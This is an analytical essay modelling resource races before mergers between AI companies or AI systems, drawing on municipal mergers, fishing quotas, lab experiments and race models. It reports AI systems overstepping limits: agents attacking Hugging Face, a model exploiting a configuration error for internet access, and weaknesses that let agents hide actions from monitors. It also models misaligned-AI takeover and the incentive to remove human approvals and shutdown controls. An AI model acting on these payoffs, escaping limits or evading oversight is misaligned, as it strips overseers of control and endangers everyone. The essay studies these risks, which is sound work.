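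Finland's municipal mergers were voluntary, which makes them more like a deal between AI systems. *Common Pool Problems in Voluntary Municipal Mergers* (Saarimaa and Tukiainen, 2014) compared changes over time in municipalities with stronger and weaker incentives to exploit their merger partners. Those with stronger incentives increased their debt and ran down their cash more, mostly to pay for investment and day-to-day services. In an earlier version, Saarimaa and Tukiainen (2013) called the size of the response somewhat surprising because the partners had chosen one another. A voluntary merger evidently does not stop partners from exploiting each other between the agreement and the date it takes effect. Wei Dai's argument that AI systems would need to check a successor only once, while building it, does not cover this period.

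Denmark reduced its number of municipalities from 271 to 98 in a 2007 reform. *Municipal Amalgamations and Common Pool Problems* (Blom-Hansen, 2010) found that local councillors used the last years before the reform to pay for local projects. Danish municipalities that would form a small part of a new unit ran down their money more than their larger partners did. *Local government amalgamations and pre-merger overspending* (Askim, Houlberg and Klausen, 2025) found similar behaviour in Norway, where mergers took effect in 2020. Smaller partners overspent more than larger ones on day-to-day services, but both overspent equally on investment.

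Not every council behaves this way. *Why some local governments choose not to free-ride when undergoing boundary reform* (Swianiewicz and Szmigiel-Rawska, 2021) noted that earlier research had found the problem in every case it investigated, then examined two voluntary mergers in Poland to learn why some governments hold back. Councils may care about their reputation with neighbours, and future partners may watch each other's budgets. AI systems that expect to be merged into a successor would have less reason to protect their reputations, but they might be much better at watching each other.

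### Why passing on debt is different from gaining a share

The municipal studies show that people act on an expected merger years ahead. They don't show that people grab resources to enlarge their share, because the councils borrowed to leave shared debts to the merged body, and borrowing did not give a municipality more votes or seats on the new council.

A council can have this motive even if nothing it does will change its share. Suppose two sides have agreed to split the prize of 100 equally, and the successor will take over their debts. Side 1 borrows 10 and spends it in a hurry on something worth only 7 to it. The successor then has 90, and each side receives 45. Side 1 ends up with 52 and side 2 with 45. If both sides do this, the successor has 80 and each side ends up with 47, less than the 50 it would have had if neither had borrowed.

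When shares depend on grabbing, however, passing the debts on to the successor doesn't change the payoffs in the basic contest. Suppose both sides borrow everything they spend on grabbing. The successor has V − x1 − x2 left after it repays the debts, and side 1 receives the fraction x1/(x1 + x2) of that, which comes to V × x1/(x1 + x2) − x1, the same payoff as before. Each side's share of the joint debt equals its share of the borrowing, so each in effect repays what it borrowed. If each side borrows 25, the successor has 50 left to divide and each side gets 25, as in the original race.

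A party that expects a merger can therefore have two reasons to act early, and an agreement that fixes the shares addresses only one of them. An AI company that knew its share would be half could still pledge future output to investors or sign long contracts that the successor would have to honour. The municipal evidence is most relevant to this danger.

The smallest partner has the strongest reason to pass on debts, because it will repay the smallest fraction of them, whereas the race for shares is fiercest between equals. Most of the later municipal studies found more overspending among the smaller partners, which fits the debt motive. Saarimaa and Tukiainen also attributed the Finnish results to cost-sharing rather than a fear of losing political power.

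Shares of power did matter after the Finnish mergers. *Municipal mergers did not bring savings but affected the service networks*, from the Finnish government research institute VATT, found that health and social care jobs moved from the smaller municipalities to the largest ones. The weaker an old municipality's representation on the new council, the more of these jobs its area lost. Smaller municipalities would have had good reason to grab seats before the merger, but elections decided the seats, so these mergers didn't test whether people would grab resources to raise their share of power.

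### What happened when a government limited spending

The Danish and Norwegian governments both anticipated this problem. Between 2004 and 2007, the Danish government required ministerial approval for loans, froze local taxes, made municipalities deposit excess cash with the state and charged fees when councils added to their budgets. Norway's government proposed limits on borrowing in May 2014 but dropped them that September after protests from local governments and opposition parties, fearing that few municipalities would volunteer to merge under such limits.

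In the final year before the mergers, Norway's merging municipalities increased spending on day-to-day services by 254 euros per person more than Denmark's did, with each group measured against non-merging municipalities in its own country. For investment the difference was 456 euros per person, almost a third of what a Norwegian municipality normally invested. Together, the two differences came to roughly 1 billion euros across the 1.5 million people in the merging Norwegian municipalities.

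The merging Danish municipalities did not increase their total spending relative to the others, but they ran down their cash and took on more long-term debt in 2006, which suggests that the limits left some gaps. The lack of a relative increase in total spending does not directly contradict Blom-Hansen's finding of last-minute spending, because a council can pay for local projects by borrowing or drawing on savings without spending more in total than its non-merging neighbours.

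Denmark also merged its municipalities under pressure from above, while Norway's mergers were mostly voluntary. Other research has found more overspending in forced mergers, so this difference would tend to make the Danish limits look less effective than they were. The Norwegian municipalities started to draw down their cash in 2016, a year before parliament enacted the reform. People who expect a merger may act before there is a formal agreement, so limits that begin with the agreement can come too late.

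Denmark's limits worked because a national government could see the accounts and withhold approval. Companies developing AI operate under governments that could do something similar, but states have no higher authority that could freeze their spending. The Norwegian government's reason for dropping the limits may also apply to AI. If restrictions start as soon as a party agrees to merge, it has a reason to put off agreeing.

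### Fishing for a larger share

Fishing quotas are a closer match to a merger that divides resources by power. When a government limits the total catch and divides it among boats, it often bases each boat's quota on its catch history, meaning what it caught in earlier years. Owners who expect this have a reason to fish more beforehand, even at a loss.

Suppose catching an extra tonne would lose the owner 200 dollars this season but raise the boat's permanent quota by 0.8 tonnes. If each tonne of quota earns a profit of 100 dollars a year, the owner recovers the loss in two and a half years and gains from then on. Other owners can do the same calculation, but if they all catch more, their shares barely change and they have taken fish that would have bred. Regulators who foresee this sometimes announce a cut-off date after which catches will not count towards quotas.

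Countries that share a fish stock also compete in this way, with no regulator above them. In the 2000s, north-east Atlantic mackerel began to appear in large numbers in Icelandic waters. Iceland's catch rose from about 4,000 tonnes in 2006 to more than 110,000 tonnes in 2008, while the European Union, Norway and the Faroe Islands were managing the stock under an arrangement that did not include Iceland. The Faroe Islands, which had received a share of about 5 per cent under that arrangement, then set their own quotas of 85,000 tonnes in 2010 and 150,000 tonnes in 2011. In 2014 the European Union and Norway agreed to give them 12.6 per cent, about 156,000 tonnes that year, in a deal that Iceland did not join.

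The Faroese share more than doubled after the islands showed how much they could catch without an agreement. In the merger model's terms, their fallback payoff had risen, and the new division reflected this. During the dispute, the countries together caught more than scientists had advised, which put at risk the fish stock they were trying to divide.

But the mackerel had also moved. With more fish in their own waters, Iceland and the Faroe Islands would probably have caught more even if they had expected no negotiation. They also argued that the old shares no longer matched where the fish were. So we can't tell from the figures how much of the fishing was ordinary and how much was meant to build a claim. Similarly, an AI company that buys many chips before a negotiation may be preparing for it, or may simply expect more customers.

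Fishing differs from the basic contest in ways that affect the size of the race. Boats sell their catch and so recover much of what they spend, which makes the race bigger, just as building power stations that the successor can still use does. But extra fishing can also shrink the prize, which the basic contest treats as fixed. Shares of a fish stock are based on recorded landings, while an AI system's ability to win a conflict would be much harder to measure. If the division depended only on what the parties could measure, they would compete to raise that measure, as boats do when their shares depend on landings and not on care for the stock.

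### People competing in the laboratory

In laboratory contests, each subject receives some money and decides how much to spend on a chance to win a prize. The chance usually equals the subject's fraction of total spending, as in the basic model. Subjects spend far more than the model predicts. In the 30 such experiments that the economist Roman Sheremeta surveyed in 2013, the median overspending was 72 per cent. With a prize of 100, two sides that overspent by that much would spend 43 each instead of 25. Together they would spend 86 to win 100, for an average gain of 7 each.

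Some of this overspending comes from motives that an AI system may not have. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, about 40 per cent of subjects spent money competing for a prize worth nothing, which suggests that they enjoyed winning. Subjects also make mistakes and care about doing better than their opponents. A system that maximised a precise goal would have no reason to spend money on a worthless prize, though it might still want to be stronger than its rival, since that would raise its share. Human overspending is therefore weak evidence that AI systems would exceed the model's prediction, but it shows that competitors don't reliably hold back just because a race wastes money.

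Most experiments that allow subjects to settle test only parts of the sequence that matters for a merger. In 2013, Erik Kimbrough and Sheremeta let one subject offer the other a payment to give up the prize before either had spent anything on the contest. Theory predicts that subjects will always settle when the offer is binding, on terms that strongly favour the proposer. Binding offers did reduce conflict, but responders rejected about 30 per cent of them, and the offers were more equal than predicted. Non-binding offers should have had no effect, because a responder could accept the payment and fight anyway, but they also somewhat reduced the resources wasted on the contest.

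The settlement in this experiment came before the arming, so it resembles an early merger more than a merger after a race. The rejections suggest that the chance to make a binding deal does not guarantee peace, even when both sides would gain from the deal. Some subjects probably refused because they thought the division was unfair. An AI system might not do that unless it had learned to, or had committed itself to rejecting low offers as a bargaining tactic.

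Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Timothy Shields then gave pairs another alternative to fighting in 2014, a fair coin toss for the prize. In theory, a side that can fight much more effectively than the other should refuse the toss. The coin toss reduced conflict between evenly matched subjects, as predicted, but also between subjects whose strengths were far apart. Some strong subjects accepted even odds although they could have expected more from fighting. People's sense of fairness may make equal divisions easier to agree on than the model implies. An aligned AI acting for people might accept such a division, but a misaligned AI might not care about fairness.

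In a 2017 experiment, Florian Morath, Kai Konrad and Luisa Herbst assigned subjects their fighting strengths and then let them bargain. When the experimenters proposed a division, the balance of strength did not affect how often the subjects fought. When the subjects chose their own demands, they fought more often if one was much stronger. Stronger subjects also obtained more in the settlements, which supports the assumption that bargaining shares follow power. Because the experimenters set the strengths, subjects could not arm, and the results cannot show how much they would have spent to become the stronger side.

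In an experiment published in 2014, Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas tested how people behave when they expect to meet again. Repeated contact often makes cooperation easier, but in this experiment the winner of a fight gained an advantage in later rounds. The more likely the game was to continue, the more often subjects fought instead of settling. Self-improving AI systems could be in the same position, where a small advantage now is worth fighting over even though settling would give both sides more today.

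In 1998 experiments by Yvonne Durham, Jack Hirshleifer and Vernon Smith, subjects divided their resources between production and fighting. Poorer subjects gained on richer ones when extra fighting effort was not very decisive, as Hirshleifer's paradox of power predicts. When it was highly decisive, richer subjects could pull further ahead. These results give some support to the model's account of who grabs most, at least among people playing for small sums. But the subjects could reverse a bad choice in the next round, while AI systems about to merge would have only one attempt.

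### Experiments with language-model agents

There seems to be no published experiment, including in 2025 and 2026, in which language-model agents build up power and then bargain over a merger where their shares depend on their power. The closest experiments test the buildup and the bargaining separately, and they used models that are now old.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues ran simulations in which eight agents each governed a fictional country and could choose actions such as negotiating, building up arms or attacking. All five language models they tested escalated at times, and the agents tended to fall into arms races. The agents may have copied how countries behave in the history and fiction they were trained on. They had no prospect of merging, and it is unclear whether they armed because they expected it to get them a better deal later.

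Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested sharing instead, also in 2024. Groups of language-model agents fished a common lake each month and could talk between catches. Most models destroyed the stock, and even the best one kept it alive in only about half the runs. The agents did better when they could communicate, and better again when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did.

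An experiment on mergers would need to vary what the agents expect. One group would know that an even split was coming, a second that the split would follow measured power, and a third that there would be no deal and they would have to fight. If the second group built up much more power than the first, the expected split would be driving the race. If it built up as much as the third, that would match the basic model's prediction that parties arm as much for a merger as for a war. Researchers would also have to give the agents private goals that depend on the final split, because an agent indifferent to the outcome has nothing to gain by grabbing resources.

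## Estimating the effect on safety work and deployment

So far the only downside of grabbing has been the resources it uses up. Grabbing can also be dangerous, because a company that hurries to train a stronger model has less time to check it and might lose control of it. Adding this danger to the basic contest gives a first estimate of how much risk the two sides would accept to gain a larger share.

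### When each unit grabbed adds to the risk

Suppose each unit that either side grabs adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that destroys everything the successor would have had. With V = 100, the chance of disaster is x1 + x2 per cent, so the prize is worth 100 − x1 − x2 on average. Side 1 receives the fraction x1/(x1 + x2) of that and has spent x1, so its payoff is

100 × x1/(x1 + x2) − 2 × x1.

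This is the basic contest, except that each unit a side grabs subtracts 2 from its payoff instead of 1. Each side grabs 12.5 instead of 25, and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. Each side expects 0.75 × 50 − 12.5 = 25, the same as when grabbing was safe. The danger halves the grabbing, but the expected loss from disaster cancels out the resources saved.

The same method works for other levels of danger.

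| Percentage points of risk per unit grabbed | Each side grabs | Chance of disaster (per cent) | Each side expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 25 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 5 | 40 | 25 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 45 | 25 |

As grabbing gets more dangerous, the sides do less of it, but the total risk still rises towards a limit of 50 per cent. Each side gets the whole benefit of a larger share but bears only its own part of the expected loss. If they had agreed on an equal split beforehand, neither would have had a reason to grab, and each would have received 50 with no risk. The payoffs also leave out everyone outside the merger, although a disaster on this scale would presumably hurt them too.

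### When one side has less to lose

Some disasters would hurt only one side. An engineered pandemic, for example, could kill most people but leave data centres running. If the disaster would hurt only side 2, side 1 still loses just 1 for each unit of power it grabs, while side 2 loses the equivalent of 2. Side 1 then grabs 22.2 and side 2 grabs 11.1. Side 1 takes two-thirds of the prize, and the chance of disaster rises to 33 per cent.

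Side 1 would act the same way if the disaster would hurt it too but it ignored the risk, though the outcome would be worse for it.

| Situation | Side 1 grabs | Side 2 grabs | Chance of disaster (per cent) | Side 1 expects to keep | Side 2 expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both exposed, both take account of the risk | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Only side 2 exposed | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
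| Both exposed, side 1 ignores the risk | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| Both exposed, both ignore the risk | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A reckless side that is exposed to the disaster gets a larger share but ends up with less than if it had been careful, 22.2 instead of 25. A side gains from recklessness only if it would survive the disaster. The incentive to be reckless therefore depends on which disasters are likely and whom they would harm.

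Some earlier models assume that the risk falls on whoever takes it. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety procedures move faster, and a disaster harms only them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a similar game in which teams share a fixed benefit in proportion to their speed of development, which is close to a split by power. In that game, a disaster wipes out the benefits of the teams that took risks. In both models, danger deters the reckless party in particular. Between an aligned and a misaligned AI, it could instead deter mostly the careful party.

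### What human approval costs

If an aligned system waits for people to approve each step it takes to gain power, and approval takes as long as the step itself, it needs twice as long for the same gain as a misaligned system that doesn't wait. We can count this as a burden of 2 per unit of power, compared with 1 for the misaligned system. The aligned system's exposure to the disaster, which the misaligned system does not share, adds another 1, for a total of 3.

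The misaligned system now grabs 18.75 and the aligned one 6.25. The aligned side's share falls from 33 to 25 per cent, and what it keeps falls from 11.1 to 6.25. But because the aligned side grabs less, the chance of disaster also falls from 33 to 25 per cent, even if the approvals never catch a mistake. Everyone exposed to the disaster benefits, while the side that waits for approval loses part of its share, so its owners have a reason to remove the approvals.

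They could also require approval only for the steps that matter most. If one step in ten needed it, the aligned system's cost per unit would be 2.1, and its share would be about 32 per cent, almost the same as with no approvals. But it is hard to decide which steps to check, because people can't safely leave that choice to a system they don't fully trust, and they may not recognise a dangerous step in advance.

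### Whether a misaligned AI would be careful too

A misaligned AI could have its own reasons to avoid recklessness. If it gains power by training stronger successors, it faces the same problem its developers faced, because a successor might have different goals. For example, an AI that aimed to make paperclips would lose as much as humans would if its successor aimed to make staples.

If half of the possible disasters are of this kind and the rest would harm only humans, the misaligned AI's cost per unit is 1.5 and the aligned side's is 2. The misaligned AI grabs 16.3 units and the aligned side 12.2, and the chance of disaster is 28.6 per cent instead of 33.3. The misaligned AI still gets the larger share, 57 per cent.

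How careful the AI would be depends on how it gains power. If it buys more chips to run copies of itself, it creates no successor with new goals, so this danger would not make it cautious. It might also understand its own goals well enough to pass them on more reliably than human developers can. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has little to protect, so it might accept a high risk that its successor's goals will differ from its own. Developers cannot rely on an AI to be cautious without knowing which of these situations it is in.

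### A race between teams that can skimp on safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

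A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds instead, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. With e = 0, a rival's success is as good as the team's own, and with e = 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to the team than a rival's win. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), or complete safety if μ/(en) is above 1.

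Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster, in per cent.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80 | 83 | 83 |

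Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Surprisingly, information about capability can also increase the risk. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks to catch up, and a strong team that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead. Teams that know nothing about capability choose an average level of safety.

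Armstrong and colleagues recommended that groups merge into joint projects, because this would reduce both enmity and the number of teams. Merging at the start ends a race between two teams, whereas two teams that expect to merge later still race in the meantime. Expecting to share the prize makes losing less bad, which has an effect like lower enmity, but under a power-based split each extra unit of capability still raises a team's share.

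The model also leaves out time. Each team chooses its safety level once, so it cannot slow down when a rival does.

### What later models change

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the higher the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, they always stop by a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will stop too. Both firms may race until disaster strikes if news of a stop travels too slowly, or if each doubts that its rival is rational enough to stop.

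In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), firms can pause and restart, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race when disaster risk is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can happen in between. Restraint is harder when rivals take longer to see a firm's new capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

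These results qualify the 2013 finding about information. In a race where each team makes one choice, knowing a rival's position gives a team a reason to cut corners. When firms can respond to each other over months or years, knowing what the rival is doing makes restraint possible. The second situation seems closer to AI development, where training takes months and firms can change their plans. However, teams in the 2013 model learn how strong their rivals are, while firms in the later models need to learn whether their rivals have stopped.

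Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three companies that each choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Faster research gives a company a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but raises the risk of a catastrophe in which all of them would lose everything. In the model, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 6 per cent.

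Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the model does not test them. Gan uses it to estimate how much each cause matters. If the companies still chose for themselves but speed no longer affected who won the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 per cent. Rivals that expected a merger and had already fixed their shares in it would be in a similar position. Gan warns that the estimate depends on the order of the steps. If each company first takes full account of the danger its own research creates, the race for the prize explains only about 39 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, instead of 91 per cent.

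Safety work can also lead companies to race faster. When Gan made every company use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 per cent, racing companies raised the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent by taking computing power away from serving customers. The risk still fell, from 75 to about 54 per cent, but the faster race cancelled part of the benefit. One company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly.

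People in an experiment also seemed to take more risks when they were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants, who chose in each round between a safe step forward and an unsafe step 1.5 times as long. Unsafe steps paid more but raised the chance of a private setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent in different groups. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but found no difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. The finding about being behind came from a later look at the data, which also suggested that people took more unsafe steps after their opponent had taken one.

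The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. But the result fits the 2013 model's prediction that a team will take more risks if it knows it is behind. It also suggests that one side's recklessness could make the other side reckless, an effect the contest model leaves out.

### How deployment speeds up

A party that expects a power-based merger has several reasons to release its AI systems early. One is that it can spend the revenue on more chips. But serving customers uses chips that could otherwise go to research. If the merger is ten years away, the revenue should buy many times more chips than serving customers takes up. If it is six months away, the party might gain more power by keeping its best model to itself and using it to develop the next one. In that case, a race would lead to fewer public releases and more internal use, which is harder for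 regulators and rivals to observe.

Another reason is to gain footholds in institutions. Once a bank or a ministry relies on an AI system, replacing it may take months. The company supplying it gains influence over decisions and perhaps protection from regulators. If the system is misaligned, the AI holds some of that influence instead of the company. Early customers are worth more than later ones, since an institution that has adopted one system has less room for another.

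Releasing early usually means testing less. Suppose each side has 10 units of power and could gain 6 more by skipping three months of extra testing, but each side that skips it adds a 5 per cent risk that both lose everything. If only side 1 skips the tests, its share of power rises from 50 to 61.5 per cent, or 58.5 per cent after allowing for the risk. If both skip them, the shares stay equal and the risk rises to about 10 per cent, so each side's expected share is 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if both had tested.

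In this example, each side would skip the tests for any risk below about 19 per cent, whatever the other does. At a risk of 18 per cent, both would therefore skip them, and each would expect only 32 instead of 50. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a similar danger for governments, whose officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind a rival. It also warns that a race encourages secrecy, which would make public debate about the risks harder.

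Faster development also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain this in *Against racing to AGI* with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the model, development stays safe as long as an actor's most capable system is within the range of capabilities the actor knows how to handle safely. When the system is about to leave that range, the actor has to hold back until safety research catches up. A race makes this harder because researchers have less time with each generation of AI before the next one arrives. Companies also have a reason to move people and AI systems from safety research to improving capabilities and fending off rivals.

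### Controls that could block a merger

Human control could also deprive an AI of the chance to merge with one that humans cannot shut down or alter, a concern Wei Dai raised in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*.

How much this would matter depends on how decisive an advantage in power is. Suppose three parties each have 25 units of power, and two can merge while the third, under human control, cannot. If each party's share is proportional to its power (m = 1 in the earlier formula), the third party's share is one-third before and after the others merge. If m = 2, its share falls from one-third to 25²/(25² + 50²), or 20 per cent. Dai's concern is therefore strongest when a small advantage in strength usually decides a conflict.

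This creates pressure to drop safety controls, separate from the pressure to move quickly. A company whose AI could not merge with a shutdown mechanism in place might remove the mechanism just before negotiations, when the AI would be most powerful and a mistake about its goals would be hardest to correct. Humans might avoid this by negotiating the deal themselves and keeping their AI as a tool. They could also ask for a successor that accepts some human control, but a rival with no such controls would want something in return. Nobody has shown that either arrangement would work.

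### Whether a deal could reward safety work

The prospect of a deal can also give developers a reason to invest in safety. A misaligned AI's demands depend on what it could get without a deal. Suppose an AI has a 20 per cent chance of taking control of a prize worth 100 and would lose nothing by failing. It would refuse any deal that gave it less than 20. If its developers improve their monitoring and security until the chance is 5 per cent, it should accept anything above 5. The improvement lets the developers keep up to 15 more of the prize in a deal, and also makes a takeover attempt less likely to succeed.

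Safety work of this kind strengthens a side as grabbing resources does, but without the danger, so it could compete for the same money. In the contest model, weakening an evenly matched party by one unit raises a company's share by about as much as adding one unit to its own power.

However, this applies only to safety work that weakens the AI a company is bargaining with. Monitoring its own model doesn't weaken a rival company's misaligned model. Research that makes accidents less likely doesn't raise a company's share either, since its rival benefits just as much. The prospect of a merger between a company and its own AI may therefore lead to more safety work, while the prospect of one between two companies or two states mostly rewards work that gives one an advantage over the other.

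Stronger safety techniques could also make an aligned AI more useful by letting people trust it with more decisions and approve fewer steps. In the earlier example, cutting approvals from every step to one in ten raised the aligned side's share from 25 to 32 per cent. A company could gain those 7 points by finding better ways to check its AI, or by trusting the AI more than it should. Its rivals and regulators might not be able to tell which it had done.

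### Whether a likely settlement justifies going faster

Matthew Barnett, of the start-up Mechanize, which builds environments for training AI systems, has argued that a powerful AI whose goals differ from ours would probably settle with humans instead of fighting them. War usually leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would. Rational parties that fight anyway do so because they are uncertain about each other's strength, cannot trust each other's promises or want something they cannot divide. Barnett sees little reason to expect these problems between humans and AI. He still puts the chance that a misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5 per cent if transformative AI arrives this century. Since he considers a settlement much more likely, and the benefits of advanced AI very large, he thinks faster development is worth the risk.

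One reply is that a settlement is likely but probably wouldn't be a good one for humans. An AI would have no selfish reason to give humans more than it would lose by fighting them, which might be very little. Barnett suggested that humans might live well on a tiny share of all resources, such as 0.01 per cent. That could be true once the AI has spread far beyond Earth, but not at the start. At the population density of Bangladesh, 8 billion people would need more than 4 per cent of the world's land, not counting farms, which now use about a third of it. Earth's resources would also be worth most to an expanding AI at the start, when any delay reduces what it could reach later.

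Both sides would also have trouble making credible promises. If the AI keeps getting stronger, it would have less to lose each year by breaking the deal. Humans would struggle to act as a single party, since no company or government can commit all of them.

The contest model adds an objection that does not depend on the AI's generosity. Barnett's argument compares a settlement with a war, but the parties also have to reach the settlement safely. In the disaster example, both sides know they will settle peacefully, yet they still run a 25 per cent risk of losing everything before they do. A high chance of settlement does not by itself justify haste if the prospect of a settlement that divides resources by power makes the preparation dangerous.

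Suppose a settlement has a 95 per cent chance of happening, and that faster development would leave humans with 10 of the 100 in it, while slower development would give safety research time to raise this to 20. The expected human share is then 9.5 with faster development and 19 with slower development, so speed would be the better choice only if the delay itself reduced the value of the larger share by more than half. If a delay did nothing to improve humans' position, Barnett's case would be much stronger, because people would lose years of benefits and gain nothing. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether humanity can use extra time to strengthen its bargaining position, and people who expect safety research to make little progress in a few more years have less reason to wait.

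### How AI companies behaved in 2026

AI companies already compete, and their conduct shows whether competitive pressure in general affects safety decisions. But they publicly explain that conduct mainly in terms of commercial rivals, loss of control and national security, so it is weak evidence of how they would act if they expected their systems to merge.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This matches the race models, in which a company loses more by pausing the closer its rivals are.

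Company leaders had described the same problem in January. As Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum that he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed, but thought a joint pause would be very hard to enforce. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development. They described every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

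OpenAI did pause, but mostly after something had gone wrong. In August it suspended part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). In September it paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026).

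OpenAI's September pause in training ended on 1 October, after it tightened security and blocked internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

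These pauses are evidence against the simplest prediction of a race model, that no company gives up time its rivals could use. They fit better with models in which companies fear a disaster that would hurt them too, since both incidents made that danger more obvious. A company may also lose customers or face new laws if it ignores a visible failure. This doesn't show that a company would pause for a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

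In September the heads of the largest AI companies began to call for slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest developers had endorsed this on a single Saturday. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. In Gan's model it does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

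On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that no incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei said would make up for part of the delay. This is the best example of a company slowing down before an accident, but six weeks is short. In Gan's calculation, even a common rule that delayed all three companies by twelve months would leave the chance of catastrophe at 47 per cent.

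Amodei also asked Congress for laws that would apply to everyone, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. The wait would slow the kind of internal use that a race encourages and that outsiders find hardest to see. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI could surpass humans, with companies having to prove their safeguards before going further. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reported an objection from David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, that large companies could afford to comply with Amodei's rules but start-ups could not. If Sacks is right, calls for restraint can also be a way to gain an advantage.

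Eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal, the United States had passed no new law on the subject. The companies could not easily agree among themselves to slow down either, because an agreement between competitors might break antitrust law. OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese version of the same article.

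## Judging whether the race could end in an attack

A race towards a merger is dangerous even if nobody wants a fight, and a party may also decide to attack instead of waiting for its share. This decision depends mainly on how much power the party expects to lose before the merger and how much a war would destroy.

### When a party would rather fight than wait

Let p be a party's present power, D the power it expects to lose before the merger, and d the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy. If the party attacks now, it wins what remains of the prize with probability p, so its expected share is p(1 − d). If it waits, a power-based merger gives it p − D. Attacking is better if p(1 − d) > p − D, which simplifies to D > pd.

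Suppose p is 0.6 and d is 0.2. With a prize of 100, an attack brings in 0.6 × 80 = 48 on average, while a merger today would bring in 60. The party therefore does better by attacking if it expects to lose more than 12 percentage points of power before the merger. If it expects to fall to 50 per cent, it does better by waiting, and if it expects to fall to 45 per cent, it does better by attacking.

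A party with a power of 0.3 would attack if it expected to lose more than 6 points. In both cases, the party attacks if the fraction of its power it expects to lose is larger than the fraction of the prize a war would destroy.

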